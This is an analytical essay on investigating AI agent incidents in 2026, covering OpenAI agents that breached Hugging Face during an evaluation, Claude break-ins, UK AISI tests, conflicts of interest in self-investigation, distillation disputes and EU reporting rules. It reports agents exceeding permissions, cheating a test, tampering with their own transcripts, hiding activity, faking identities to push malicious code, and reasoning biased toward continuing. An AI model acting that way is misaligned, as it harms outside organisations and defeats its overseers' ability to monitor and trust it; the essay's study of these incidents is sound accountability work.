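- In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents getting onto the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, another team followed up an automated security alert and found activity linked to the message board and to the test the agents were taking.
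- On 5 July, an outage led OpenAI to open a security incident.

The June alert did not stop the evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a study of that year's agent incidents, reports that OpenAI's repairs after the outage erased the agents' message board, and that the agents set it up again on 8 July. The repairs therefore erased some of the earliest evidence before anyone knew it would be needed.

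The attack on Hugging Face happened between 10 and 12 July. Hugging Face also missed a warning, because its security software linked the first signs together but did not rate the alert as serious enough to call out the staff on duty. The company disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reports that Hugging Face suspected an AI agent acting on its own but did not know which model was responsible. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI identified the model, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

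OpenAI connected its own incident to Hugging Face's partly by luck. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* gives the sequence. On 16 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether it was affected. On 19 July, OpenAI identified an attack on its own internal systems, linked it to the evaluation and began cancelling the affected credentials. The next day it asked for help with some Hugging Face credentials its investigation had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

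Hugging Face's records did not identify the model, so it could not have made the link alone. (Chocron and colleagues designed their marker method for this kind of problem.)

On 28 July, Hugging Face published a technical timeline that Willison's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) called "extremely detailed". Its forensic analysis covered roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. OpenAI had so far offered seven bullet points, according to Fortune's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026).

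OpenAI followed with its own technical report on 26 August, in which it conceded that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on them.

For about four weeks, the fullest public account came from the victim, Hugging Face. This is a good example of horizontal accountability, because Hugging Face had its own evidence and did not need OpenAI's permission to publish it. But Hugging Face could see only what the agents had done to its systems, while OpenAI held the evidence of what the agents were trying to achieve and why nobody had stopped them.

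### An outside inquiry on OpenAI's terms

OpenAI invited two non-profit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published the terms along with their findings:

- The three of them did the work over six days at OpenAI's offices, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. The original plan was for two days.
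- OpenAI set the period they could examine, which ran from 26 June to 13 July.
- They agreed seven questions with OpenAI, mostly about which models took part, what the agents did, how they reasoned, and whether they collaborated or hid their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh question, on whether the test itself had contributed.
- They could read transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and they spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.
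- They could not run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said its own researchers could not run it either.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had contained more than 100.
- OpenAI paid no fee, but it supplied free API credits. The team used about $400,000 worth.

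Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They also edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

The limits on scope probably protected OpenAI more than the redactions. The warning in late May came before the dates the team was permitted to examine. The June alert fell within those dates, but the seven questions did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans for fixing the problem. The team could therefore establish what the agents had done, but not whether anyone at OpenAI should have stopped them. In Bovens's terms, OpenAI answered to an outside forum only for its agents' conduct.

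### Evidence that arrived late

The investigators began with about 80 transcripts and part of the message board. During the first visit, OpenAI gave them about 200 more transcripts and, late on the last day, all 1.2 million entries from the board. In the draft they submitted on 1 August, Wijk and colleagues warned that they could not yet draw confident conclusions.

On the second visit, the team learned that OpenAI staff had chosen the transcripts by searching for signs of steps in the intrusion. Transcripts chosen this way are useful for reconstructing the attack, but they contain little information about what the agents were doing the rest of the time. The team estimated that the transcripts covered only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the analysis and put the share at roughly 30%.

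For the third visit, OpenAI used a simple search to find the agents that had used the message board, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts. The team tested this set by picking 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the agent that wrote each one. They traced 93 messages to the exact action and another six only to an agent.

One miss in 100 is a good result, although the true miss rate could be about 5% because of sampling error. The test also couldn't detect agents that communicated only outside the board. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through the same system. Wijk and colleagues thought this estimate was consistent with what they had seen but did not check it carefully.

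The extra transcripts changed the findings. Greenblatt, quoted by Jackson and Ford, wrote that the team's understanding of what had happened "shifted greatly" during the last visit. With nearly all the transcripts, the investigators could work out who had written and read each message, which let them follow large projects involving hundreds of agents. They also found that some agents had altered their own transcripts to show a different command from the one they ran. About 7% of the transcripts contained such entries. The ones the team found were small, obvious tests, but subtler tampering would have been harder to notice. If the inquiry had ended after the second visit, the public report would probably have missed the tampering.

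Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), far more than three people could read in six days. The team delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the incident. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Wijk and colleagues describe three problems with relying on it:

- It made mistakes and poor judgements, some of which they did not catch for some time.
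- It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so its summaries may have been too charitable.
- It might have lied. They noticed no case of this but were not confident that they would have.

Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation", Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports. Using another developer's model would have avoided the awkwardness of having a participant analyze the incident, but OpenAI would probably have had to let a competitor's system process its confidential transcripts. The team spot-checked the analysis by hand where it could, and says a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time without AI.

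### The case for accepting limited access

Wijk and colleagues admit in a footnote that they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents in future, and that this knowledge affected their judgement calls while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They add that "we stand by our substantive claims and conclusions".

The admission is to their credit, but readers can't tell which passages it applies to. The numbers are probably more reliable than the wording, because writers worried about future access are more likely to soften a sentence than to change a count of agents.

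Jackson and Ford credit OpenAI for bringing in outsiders and describe the three as among the most respected researchers in their field. They object that OpenAI "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw" and will also decide what to do about the findings. They accept that there could be legitimate reasons for the limits, but think a company whose model escaped should not set them.

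Wijk and colleagues answer that bringing in independent researchers early, while the company is still investigating, is very valuable. They also want to reduce the disincentives to sharing bad news. Their experience partly supports them, since OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually provided most of what they had asked for. If they had refused the first offer because it was too narrow, the public might have had only OpenAI's account.

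Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, has also said that the public shouldn't have to rely on companies to volunteer, so the two sides disagree less than they appear to. She told Axios that the industry needs rules "enforced uniformly and fairly". Voluntary access seems worth having as a start, but developers are least likely to offer it when they have the most to hide, which is the main argument for compulsory investigation.

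Before this inquiry began, METR had described what a full one would need. The table compares those needs with what the investigators got, based on The Decoder's summary.

| What METR wants | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce its behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, covering a little over 90% of activity on the message board from 7 to 13 July |
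| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None, because training was out of scope |
| For the most thorough inquiries, experiments that leave out parts of the training data | None |

METR also wants independent researchers to lead such inquiries, or at least review them in depth, and accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

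Interviews depend on employees feeling free to talk. OpenAI later fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with outside evaluators, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. One of them confirmed having been OpenAI's contact for METR and Redwood during the incident reviews. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Other employees may now be more careful about what they tell outsiders, although this evidence does not show that OpenAI punished anyone for helping the inquiry.

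### Who acted, and why

Attribution is usually easier for an agent incident than for misuse, because the developer can recognise its own model once it looks in the right place. Finding out why the agent acted as it did is much harder.

Lemieux and Abouzeid studied 18 incidents from 2026 and grouped them into 16 rows. They separately rated their confidence that an AI agent had carried out the act and their confidence in the explanation. The table shows seven of the rows.

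| Incident | Confidence about who acted | Confidence about why |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | High | Medium, contested |
| Claude's four break-ins during tests | High | Medium, revised |
| Unauthorised actions in British government tests | High | Medium |
| Three attempts to exploit public data providers | High or medium | Medium |
| OpenAI agent that used a leaked key and made up data | High | Low |
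| Experiment in which pricing agents colluded | High | High |
| Blog post attacking a software maintainer | Low | Low |

They had high confidence about who acted in 13 of the 16 rows, but high confidence about why in only one, the academic pricing experiment. This is partly because they rated an explanation "high" only if a controlled comparison or independent evidence supported it, and few developers' accounts have either. The ratings therefore reflect how little outside checking there has been as well as how hard it is to explain an agent's behaviour. The sample also includes only incidents that somebody noticed and disclosed.

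Two investigations of the Hugging Face attack blamed the same agents but explained the attack differently. Hugging Face's forensic team concluded that the agents had tried to steal the test's answers, which they had inferred were stored on the company's servers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers and mostly wanted to learn how the automated grader worked, because they assumed in their reasoning that it would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI agrees that most of the agents already had the right answer, and adds that the grader made no such check.

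Anyone looking only at Hugging Face's servers would naturally have suspected theft. A day after the inquiry had found otherwise, Jackson and Ford still wrote that the agents attacked "to obtain the answers".

The remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If the agents wanted the answers, OpenAI could have stored the answers somewhere safer. Agents trying to fool a grader would have kept looking for another way. Cotra told Axios that relying only on more secure test environments is a "losing battle".

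Knowing the agents' aims also does not establish where those aims came from. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks cannot be solved in the intended way, which gave many agents a reason to cheat. The Next Web reports that OpenAI also found its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. The outside team could not test this finding because its terms excluded training. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI called the incident a failure of alignment (getting a model to pursue the aims its developer intended) as much as of security.

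### Anthropic changes its explanation

Anthropic had a similar case when Claude broke into outside organisations. On 30 July it described the break-ins as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. In these tests, the instructions included the false statement about internet access. Anthropic based its assessment partly on Claude's written reasoning, in which Claude stated that it was in a simulation.

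In September the company concluded that this reasoning had been biased towards the answer that let Claude continue. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe the evidence from its follow-up experiments:

- Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, was more willing to admit that it might be doing harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers.
- Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but treated being able to reach the company's systems as permission to attack them. It attacked significantly less often when Anthropic added signs that the attack was unauthorised.
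- When Anthropic recreated the incidents, Mythos 5 acted harmfully in about 80% of runs and newer models in about 30%.

The last result doesn't fit well with the first explanation, because models facing the same situation should have behaved more alike if the false instruction had been the only cause. The Opus result suggests that the instructions still mattered, so both explanations are probably partly right.

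The July explanation suited Anthropic because it placed more of the fault in the test set-up than in the product the company sells. But Anthropic also ran the experiments that undermined that explanation and published the results. Nobody outside the company seems to have confirmed the new explanation. METR was still reviewing the incidents when Lemieux and Abouzeid compiled their evidence, and no result appears to be public yet.

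The episode also shows that a model's chain of thought, though useful as evidence, may not accurately describe what happened. An investigator should test it against how the model behaves when the circumstances change.

### Two inquiries that needed no invitation

Transluce, an independent research laboratory, investigated agents without a developer's permission. Using public records from urlquery.net, a service that scans web addresses, it found three occasions between 25 May and 21 June when agents tried, without success, to exploit public data providers after an ordinary request failed. The targets were a university's digital library, the statistics site Data USA and an Australian government health agency.

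Transluce linked two of the three to OpenAI's agents because their targets, tactics and timing matched. Security firms identify human hackers in a similar way, and Transluce's inference carries the same risk of confusing similar groups. The researchers traced the behaviour back to 6 March. They wrote that this is "consistent with, but does not prove," the idea that agents were learning the behaviour across training runs. They would have needed OpenAI's training records to prove it.

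Transluce chose its own dates and questions and negotiated no redactions, but it could not read the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues could, but only for the period OpenAI chose. The dates the two teams covered were complementary, since all three attempts that Transluce found were from before 26 June, outside the period that OpenAI let the other team examine.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave several models internet access for 122 hacking tests between 25 and 28 July, within a week of OpenAI's announcement. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that the institute had not sanctioned, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to persuade a real software maintainer to accept malicious code, then, when challenged, edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A maintainer who refused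 the code and a member of the public who isolated it prevented any harm.

The institute found mistakes in some of its own prompts, as Anthropic had, but said these "do not fully explain the behaviors", because some agents acted the same way with correct instructions. It also published the total number of tests, which the companies did not do for their incidents. Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, but the usual safeguards were off in these tests, so that figure cannot be a rate for ordinary use.

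Heydari's work suggests that public agencies sometimes protect themselves, as companies do. The institute was open in this case, though it too was investigating itself.

### What public authorities have done

Hugging Face's report to the FBI does not appear to have led to charges. American hacking offences generally require a person to have acted knowingly or intentionally, and nobody directed this attack. Prosecutors could investigate the people who let the evaluation continue after the warnings, but carelessness is not usually enough for these offences.

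State attorneys general have been more active. On 4 August, fifteen of them told OpenAI to preserve all its records of the breach, including notes an agent had left itself about escaping its controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). This was a sensible first step, particularly because OpenAI's repairs in early July had already erased one version of the message board.

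Three states then issued subpoenas, which OpenAI cannot simply decline as it could have declined METR's requests:

- The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced its subpoena on 24 August, alleging a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". A week earlier, OpenAI had said it would slow the development of its models while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Reuters' *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).
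- California opened an investigation in September and had served a subpoena by early October, as CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* also reports. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, wants more detail about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose.
- Delaware's Department of Justice served one a year after approving OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit structure, according to Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*.

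The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, has also reportedly begun examining OpenAI and other developers. None of these authorities appears to have published findings.

State investigators do not always have legal powers suited to AI incidents. Alabama issued its subpoena, *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026), under a law on deceptive trade practices. Such laws mainly concern whether a business misled people. The state may obtain internal messages that METR never saw, but its lawyers have less reason than METR to work out why the agents behaved as they did, and they may lack the expertise.

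There is also much more to investigate than one intrusion. The METR and Redwood inquiry covered 18 days, but Duball reports that by 30 September OpenAI had sent notices to 100 outside organisations about unauthorised or disruptive activity by its models.

US Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation into OpenAI in September and asked the company for internal communications and technical information by 1 October. He complained that the outside investigators had "limited visibility", according to *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026). OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. Senator Richard Blumenthal also asked about restrictions on the independent investigators, according to TechSpot.

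The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that House Democrats wrote to both OpenAI and Anthropic, and that a British regulator said it was monitoring the problem. The letters put pressure on the companies, but a company can refuse to answer one unless a congressional committee follows it with a subpoena.

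## Conflicts of interest in what is investigated and published

An investigator has a conflict of interest when an honest finding could cost them something, or a dishonest one could benefit them. A company need not lie to give in to one. It can report nothing false and still choose which questions to ask and which cases to publish. Private investigators of AI incidents face four conflicts:

- They investigate themselves, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when their agents broke into other organisations.
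- They depend on the company they are investigating for access or income.
- They make money from the threat they describe.
- They protect their own property and present this as protecting the public.

Conflicts of interest give companies that investigate themselves a reason to understate problems, and companies that sell protection a reason to exaggerate them.

### What developers admit about themselves

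Developers lose customers when they strictly enforce rules against misuse. In April 2026 the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that leading American AI companies police misuse with "mixed success", and that they have to weigh preventing it against keeping their products easy to access.

If self-interest decided everything, threat reports would describe only successes. But Anthropic included several failures in its September 2026 report:

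- In May it banned the operators of a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries access to Claude. One request had sought help with a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily. The platform was back within days, and Claude then wrote much of the code that sent sensitive biology questions to more permissive models.
- Its biological classifier let two projects on venoms and toxins go ahead largely unimpeded. Anthropic says this was "by design", because the classifier is meant to stop novices from making known weapons.
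- A Chinese studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake people on dating apps, who talked to at least 25,000 real ones in two weeks. In a few of the chats Anthropic sampled, Claude's reasoning recognised the harm, but it stayed in character anyway.

Some of these admissions also support policies Anthropic favours. It concludes from the toxin cases that the only safe way to offer advanced biological capabilities is through "trusted user programs", in which the company checks who its users are. That may be correct, but a company can more easily admit a failure that supports a policy it favours than one that shows an employee ignored an alarm.

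The reports contain less about how long misuse went on before the company acted. Anthropic gives figures for two weeks of the dating operation but not the date it began. In its February report, Google Threat Intelligence Group usually ends a case by stating that it disabled the user's assets, but not how long the user had been active. Threat reports also leave out agent incidents, because they cover what other people do with a model. Anthropic disclosed Claude's break-ins separately.

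Outsiders can prove that a company left something out only if they learn about it from another source. Hugging Face had its own records of the July intrusion, so it could show how little OpenAI had said about it. In most incidents, no outsider has independent evidence, so the number of known omissions is a poor estimate of the total.

### What companies tell investors

US securities law gives listed companies a stronger reason to be candid, because they must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important and can be liable for misleading statements. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) tested how much companies disclose about harm from AI under this duty.

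The study covered 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or used the AI systems involved. It sorted the incidents and the risks in the filings into the same 24 types, such as discrimination and security vulnerabilities. For 1,901 incidents, it could compare a company's disclosures from before and after the incident.

| When the company disclosed that type of risk | Incidents | Share |
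|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

A company could count as having disclosed a risk without ever mentioning the incident. Companies reported the incident itself in only 33 cases (1.7%).

Disclosure depended heavily on who was harmed. The filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini told a student to die, and changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had disclosed the type of risk behind the first incident but not the second.

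Fraud is the most relevant category for misuse. Companies never disclosed the risk in 42% of fraud cases, most of which involved someone using the company's system to cheat others. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that the victims bear most of the loss in these cases and that platforms have broad protection from liability for what others post.

These omissions are not necessarily violations, because the law requires companies to inform investors, not victims. Disclosure is also improving. The share of incidents whose risk type never appeared in filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

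The study has other limits. It covers only companies registered with the American securities regulator, so it leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, although OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. The databases rely on media coverage, so they miss unreported incidents. The matching is generous, since a general warning about AI errors can count as disclosure of a later accident. Two Claude models did most of the labelling, though the main one agreed closely with a human on a sample of 100 incidents.

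The study therefore can't establish how candid the leading developers are, but it shows that a legal duty to disclose mostly reveals the harms it was written to cover.

### Why forensic firms write less down

Companies often bring in a forensic firm after a serious break-in, and a law firm often hires it. The security firm CrowdStrike reported that outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020.

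The main attraction is legal privilege. American law lets clients keep communications with their lawyers confidential when the purpose is legal advice, and this protection can extend to experts the lawyers hire to help them. A separate rule protects documents prepared because of an expected lawsuit. If either protection covers a forensic report, people who sue the company may never see it.

Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, studied what this does to investigations. Between 2020 and 2022 they held 69 interviews of 30 to 60 minutes with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. They found that lawyers often:

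- told forensic firms not to recommend improvements to the client's security
- restricted direct contact between the forensic firm and the client
- insisted on firms that did not know the client's network well
- limited which of the client's own staff could see the findings
- refused to give insurers, regulators or the police anything in writing

Lawyers were increasingly telling forensic firms not to write a final report. Without one, the client may struggle to learn from the break-in it paid to investigate.

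Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews can't establish how common each practice is. They did not record the interviews because early participants were uncomfortable with being recorded, and they did not interview companies' general counsel. But they spoke to lawyers from 70% of the law firms that worked with more than two major cyber insurers. They also sent their findings to the participants, who suggested only minor changes.

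Hiring investigators through a law firm does not always keep their reports secret. After the theft of data on 100 million Capital One customers in 2019, the bank and its law firm, Debevoise & Plimpton, hired Mandiant to investigate at the law firm's direction, as Schwarcz and colleagues describe. A court later ordered the bank to hand over Mandiant's report. Debevoise's *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026) warns that courts have "increasingly chipped away" at protection for such reports, but still suggests that outside lawyers hire the investigators. Companies have more reason to avoid written reports when a court may order them to hand those reports over.

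There appears to be no comparable study of AI incidents, and the public record is mixed. METR and Redwood's researchers published their findings about OpenAI's agents and the terms of their access, which would make little sense if the aim had been to preserve privilege. Privilege would also be hard to claim for a developer's routine monitoring. In a case about the health insurer Premera Blue Cross, a court held that privilege did not cover security audits done before a breach, because they were "normal business functions".

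Privilege is much more likely to cover a special inquiry after a death or a major intrusion, particularly if the developer expects to be sued. OpenAI now faces dozens of lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge and several subpoenas over Hugging Face, so its lawyers have good reason to want control of the next inquiry. Privilege could hide an expert's analysis of why an agent acted as it did, which is usually harder for an outsider to reconstruct than the events in the logs. It would not hide the logs, because it protects communications and not the underlying facts.

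Investigators' dependence on a company for access can distort an inquiry even when no lawyers are involved and the company doesn't pay them. OpenAI paid METR and Redwood's researchers no fee, but they admitted that concern about future access had affected some of their judgement calls.

An outside expert can also lose credibility because the company chose them. When Amazon raised security concerns about two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, Anthropic brought in a leading bug hunter who had advised the government to help assess them. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that the administration then cast the researcher as a "radical Democrat". The attack did not address whether the assessment was right, but it would have been harder to make against an expert both sides had chosen.

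### Selling protection against the threat

In its February threat report, Google invites readers to request a demonstration of its threat intelligence product. A company that sells such a product benefits if readers find its threat reports alarming.

Yet in the same report Google Threat Intelligence Group says it has not seen government hackers or propagandists achieve breakthroughs that "fundamentally alter the threat landscape". A company that only wanted to frighten customers would be unlikely to write this. Google also sells AI, so it has a reason not to make Gemini look dangerous. The two interests may partly cancel out, but readers can't tell which one shaped a particular sentence.

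Anthropic's September report includes a comparison that favors its newest product. Anthropic says researchers at the Chinese developer Zhipu gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable because of its safeguards. They reportedly switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's leading model, whose safeguards they considered weaker. Anthropic could see how Zhipu used Claude, but readers have only Anthropic's word for what Zhipu thought of the other company's model.

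### Distillation as a security threat or a commercial dispute

Developers often distil their own models, training a small model on a larger one's answers to make a cheaper version, and Google sells tools for this. The dispute is about companies that distil a rival's model without permission. Anthropic reports such unauthorized distillation alongside espionage and fraud, and Google puts it ahead of government hacking in its February report.

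In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September it was attributing to Alibaba more than 151 million exchanges made between May and July alone.

Anthropic argues that distillation is a security risk because a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so whoever controls it could use it for cyberattacks or weapons. In its own research, Anthropic found that distillation can pass on dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. It also says distillation lets Chinese companies get around American limits on advanced chips, and uses this to argue for keeping those limits, which hold back some of its competitors.

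The harm from fraud doesn't depend on any prediction about whether the resulting models will be dangerous. Anthropic says distillers often get access through stolen payment cards and API keys, which harms the owners. It also found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had breached their own customers' privacy by secretly sending Claude their requests, which contained passwords and company documents.

Google describes distillation in calmer terms, saying that it does not usually put ordinary users at risk and that the danger is "concentrated among model developers and service providers". It describes those responsible as private companies and researchers around the world.

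Developers have a commercial motive to stop distillation. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026), an economics paper, explains that a distiller saves on data and can offer similar capabilities at a lower price. A developer would want to prevent this even if the copied model were safe.

Sokhansanj (2026) argues in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that distillation is not theft. Copyright is a poor fit because an AI system can't be an author. Distillers don't copy the model's code, and a trade secret claim is difficult when any customer can get the same kind of answer. Breaking the terms of service usually isn't a computer crime, though using false identities to get around a ban might be. He wants governments to target the fraudulent access rather than give developers new rights over what their models write.

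In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, the researcher Nathan Lambert likewise says the real problem is abuse of access, and that distillation is standard practice. When asked in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, Elon Musk answered, "Partly." Lambert fears that a broad crackdown would mostly hurt American academics and small companies that rely on open models.

Anthropic's later findings weaken two of Sokhansanj's points. He wrote in July that the trade secret argument would be different if distillers could obtain a model's full private reasoning, and that there was no evidence they could. In September Anthropic reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had obtained it. He also doubted that distillation mattered much, because DeepSeek had built one of China's best models with only 150,000 known exchanges. Anthropic has since counted 12.1 million exchanges from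 DeepSeek in 14 days. Anthropic benefits from both findings and has published little that would let outsiders check the counts.

His main objection still stands, because a large number of exchanges does not show how much more dangerous the resulting model is. He wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to measure the added danger. Anthropic could help by publishing its distillation experiments in enough detail for others to repeat them.

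The American government has largely adopted the developers' view. A White House memo in April accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns, after similar accusations from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September three security agencies named six Chinese companies. Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reports that China's commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral practice and accused Washington of a double standard.

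The agencies' advisory is corroboration if they had their own intelligence, but it adds much less if they relied mostly on the companies' logs. The disputed description has since spread to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *US Accuses Chinese AI Firms of Systematic Theft of AI Models* (2026), which calls the practice "industrial-scale theft" as though that were settled.

The description can justify stronger measures. The agencies suggest that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Google already uses defences that can make its answers less useful for training. Unlike a banned user, someone who unknowingly gets worse answers would not know to complain and may rely on them.

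On present evidence, the stolen keys and exposed customer data belong in a threat report because they harm outsiders. The copying itself looks mainly like a commercial dispute, and developers should describe it that way until someone has measured the danger. The copying does little to justify secretly giving customers worse answers.

### When honesty pays

Companies have reasons to be candid. A business that connects Claude to its systems wants to know how Claude fails, and may put more trust in a supplier that tells it. Competitors and security researchers can embarrass a company they catch hiding something. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research that found share prices react less to an AI incident when the company had already disclosed the risk.

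Developers have also published findings unfavorable to them. Anthropic ran the experiments that undermined its explanation for Claude's break-ins, and OpenAI conceded that it could have acted sooner on early warnings. These disclosures suggest that developers care about more than looking good in the short term.

But OpenAI made its concession after Hugging Face had published a detailed timeline. A company gains most from candour when the truth is likely to come out anyway, because it can get credit for disclosing it first. When only the developer has the records, competitors have nothing to check and customers don't know what to ask. Anthropic's experiments are better evidence of good faith, since nobody outside the company could have forced it to disclose that result.

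### What auditing and forensic science offer

Auditors and crime laboratories have faced similar problems for decades. Their safeguards would need some adaptation, and each suits a different conflict.

| Conflict | Existing safeguard | Possible use in AI incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating oneself | Outside auditors choose which records to test | An outside reviewer sets the dates and draws a random sample of logs |
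| Depending on the subject | A committee of independent directors hires a listed company's auditor, not its managers | A fund that all large developers pay into chooses and pays the investigator |
| Profiting from the threat | American law bars auditors from selling many other services to companies they audit | An investigator may not sell the developer a fix for what it finds |
| Protecting one's own property | Some crime laboratories hide details that could bias an examiner | A reviewer judges suspicious traffic without knowing whether it came from a competitor |

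Blind testing would be particularly useful for checking accusations of distillation. Houston's crime laboratory slips mock cases into its examiners' ordinary work to test their accuracy. An outside body could send a developer a mixture of simulated distillation and legitimate research that looks repetitive. The results would show how often the developer accuses innocent customers, which it has little commercial reason to find out.

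Random samples and independent funding would not stop a company from publishing only the cases that suit it. The company could address this by committing in advance to a rule for which cases it publishes. Anthropic already scores misuse cases, so it could promise to publish at least a short summary of every case above a fixed score, including how long the user was active before anyone noticed.

Auditors also have a poor record when they want to keep a client. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's misleading accounts while earning large consulting fees from the company, and the scandal helped bring about the current American restrictions on auditors in 2002. Companies still pay their own auditors. A shared fund would go further, but someone other than the developers would have to run it.

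Privilege needs a different remedy, because lawyers can still tell an independent investigator not to write anything down. Schwarcz and colleagues propose keeping incident response confidential whether or not a lawyer directs it, while requiring companies to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis. Companies would then have less reason to make investigators go through lawyers to advise engineers, and regulators would still learn what went wrong.

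## Public oversight: reporting laws, their gaps and proposed remedies

Governments already require AI developers to report some incidents. Each requirement targets a particular kind of harm, such as dangerous products, catastrophes or images of child abuse. Many of the incidents private investigators handle don't fit any of these categories well.

### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 55 applies to companies that make general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Article 73 applies to companies that make high-risk AI systems, such as software for filtering job applications or marking exams. Both concern serious incidents, in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

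- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious harm to property or the environment
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights

Article 55 requires companies to report "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in days. The deadlines are in a code of practice that companies can sign to show that they comply. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), a signatory must report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, send updates every four weeks, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The reports must cover the chain of events, the model's involvement and the root causes. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the limit for a serious cybersecurity breach as five days. The European Commission says that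 reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This assurance should make companies more willing to report.

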